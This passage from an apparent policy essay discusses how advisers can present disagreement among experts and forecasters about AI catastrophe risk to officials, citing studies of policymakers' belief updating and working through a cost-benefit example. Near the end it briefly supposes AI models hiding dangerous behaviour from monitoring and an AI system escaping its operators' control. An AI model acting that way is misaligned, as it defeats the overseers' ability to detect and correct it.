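But a loss of belief isn't always a bad result. Gustafson and Rice count it as negative when people become less convinced by a message, which makes sense for a vaccination campaign. When AI experts really do disagree, an official who becomes less certain after reading about it has understood the brief. An adviser can take these studies as a warning about losing trust, but they don't show that officials make worse decisions when they know about a disagreement. Officials aren't among the review's four categories of participants, and nearly half of the publications used students or university staff.

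### Experiments with officials

Researchers have tested some officials directly, mostly on how they use studies of public programmes. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to show policymakers, practitioners and researchers the results of development programmes. Participants changed their minds more in response to good news than bad, and took relatively little notice of confidence intervals, which show how precise a result is. Before seeing any results, the policymakers were more optimistic and more certain than the other groups, although they said they knew less about the programmes.

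If officials read AI estimates in the same way, many will remember a median and forget the range that follows it. An adviser who wants the spread to influence a decision could put it in the main sentence, for example "Four in ten experts say at least 10 per cent." Officials might also give more weight to the sceptics' low estimates because they are good news. This is a guess, because good news in the experiment meant that a programme worked, not that a danger was small.

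Officials also seem to judge evidence partly by sample size. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) report experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn research results, changed their beliefs after learning them, and valued larger studies more. Nakajima (2021) found that US state and local education officials also preferred larger studies, as well as studies from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational studies.

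Officials would probably be more impressed by 2,778 survey responses than by an eight-week debate among 22 people, even if they wanted to know why experts disagree, which the survey can't explain. A large sample also doesn't make up for the 85 per cent of researchers who didn't respond. An adviser who cites the survey should give the response rate beside the number of responses, because officials may otherwise treat the sample size as proof of quality.

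A trusted person's recommendation can also outweigh some of the data. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and Kc asked policymakers to choose between programmes that would raise enrolment rates. The policymakers would accept an estimated effect 5 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. An official who knows a prominent member of one AI camp may similarly side with that camp whatever the chart shows, which is a reason to identify camps by their arguments and keep individual names in an annex.

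None of these four studies asked officials to act on conflicting probabilities of a catastrophe. They are the best guide to how officials treat evidence, but the insurers are a better guide to how people decide when experts disagree. Officials working on AI have to assess evidence and make decisions while experts disagree, and neither group had to do both.

### One decision at two prices

How much the format matters also depends on what the government is deciding. Suppose that a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and that the government values the loss at £100 trillion. These figures are illustrative. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe without the measure, the expected benefit is

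*p* × 0.1 × £100 trillion = *p* × £10 trillion

The measure breaks even when this equals its cost. If it costs £1 billion, the break-even probability is 0.01 per cent, or 1 in 10,000. If it costs £500 billion, the break-even probability is 5 per cent. The tournament's medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100 give these results:

| Estimate used | Probability | Expected benefit | Worth £1 billion? | Worth £500 billion? |
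|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 2.13% | £213 billion | Yes | No |
| AI experts' median | 12% | £1,200 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Equal weight to both | 7.07% | £707 billion | Yes | Yes |

Both medians are far above the threshold for the £1 billion measure, so an official can buy it without deciding which group to believe. Only the experts' median is high enough to justify spending £500 billion. The disagreement between the groups changes the choice only for measures costing between £213 billion and £1,200 billion, because cheaper measures are worth buying on either estimate and more expensive ones on neither.

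Even for the £500 billion measure, the official doesn't need to decide that one group is right. If *w* is the weight given to the experts' median, the measure breaks even when

*w* × 12 + (1 − *w*) × 2.13 = 5

so *w* is about 0.29. An official who gives the AI experts more than 29 per cent of the weight should buy the measure. This is an easier question than asking who is right, because someone who mostly trusts the superforecasters could still give the experts a third of the weight.

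An official can use the same figures to estimate what better evidence could be worth. If the official thinks each group is equally likely to be right, buying the £500 billion measure makes sense on average. But if the superforecasters are right, the government loses £287 billion (500 − 213). Finding out first would avoid a one in two chance of that loss, which is worth about £144 billion on average. This is an upper limit, because no study could settle the matter completely, and waiting for an answer could also be dangerous. Even so, the estimate is a strong argument for paying for research before an expensive decision. For the £1 billion measure, finding out which group is right would be worth nothing, because the official would buy it either way.

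Other assumptions can matter as much as the experts' disagreement. If the measure removed 4 per cent of the risk instead of 10, the threshold at a cost of £500 billion would rise to 12.5 per cent, above both medians. If it still removed 10 per cent but the government valued the loss at £250 trillion, the threshold would fall to 2 per cent, below both. An adviser who wrote only about the probability of catastrophe could therefore leave out a deciding question, such as whether the measure would work.

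The official also has to match the probability to the loss. The tournament's medians for extinction, 3 and 0.38 per cent, leave out catastrophes short of extinction, and a government would presumably value extinction at more than £100 trillion, so they don't match the £100 trillion figure. Using them together would make the £500 billion measure look like a waste of money on either group's view.

### What each format does best

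A median is useful because officials often remember one number, and if the adviser doesn't provide it, a newspaper or lobbyist may. It is also easy to compare from year to year as long as the question stays the same. It suits a register that lists dozens of risks on one page, where officials only need to choose which ones to examine further. The mean is usually better for a cost-benefit calculation.

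A range can be enough when every estimate leads to the same choice. The lowest estimate from the ten invented experts was 0.1 per cent, which is ten times the threshold for the £1 billion measure, so the official needs no detail about the other estimates. For a £500 billion measure, the threshold of 5 per cent falls inside the range of 0.1 to 80 per cent, so the official would need to know how the estimates are spread.

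The main advantage of a full distribution is that officials can apply their own thresholds. Four of the ten invented experts give estimates above the 5 per cent needed for the £500 billion measure. A ministry considering a cheaper measure could draw a different line on the same chart without asking the adviser for another number. The research on trust is also a reason to use distributions rather than vague words, since readers seem to accept numerical uncertainty fairly well. A distribution therefore suits expensive decisions where the experts' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. The chart should show dots instead of a cumulative curve, with a sentence below it on where most of the answers lie.

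Named camps are the best format when officials can act on the reasons for a disagreement. If sceptics think monitoring will catch dangerous AI behaviour and worried experts think models will hide it, a government can pay for tests of monitoring. Giving the camps equal space still risks false balance. The experiments suggest describing the disagreement point by point and including each camp's own doubts, even if this makes the brief longer.

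Words are most useful for describing the quality of the evidence, as in the IPCC's ratings. If an adviser uses words for probability, the brief should give the numerical range in the same sentence, because readers tend to misunderstand the words even when they have the numbers, and misunderstand them more without the numbers.

Scenarios suit plans that have to work whichever experts are right. Even if experts disagree about how likely an AI system is to escape its operators' control, an emergency planner can ask who would shut down the data centre and whether that person could be reached at night. Scenarios are little help in deciding how much to spend on the plan, so a finance ministry will still ask for a probability.
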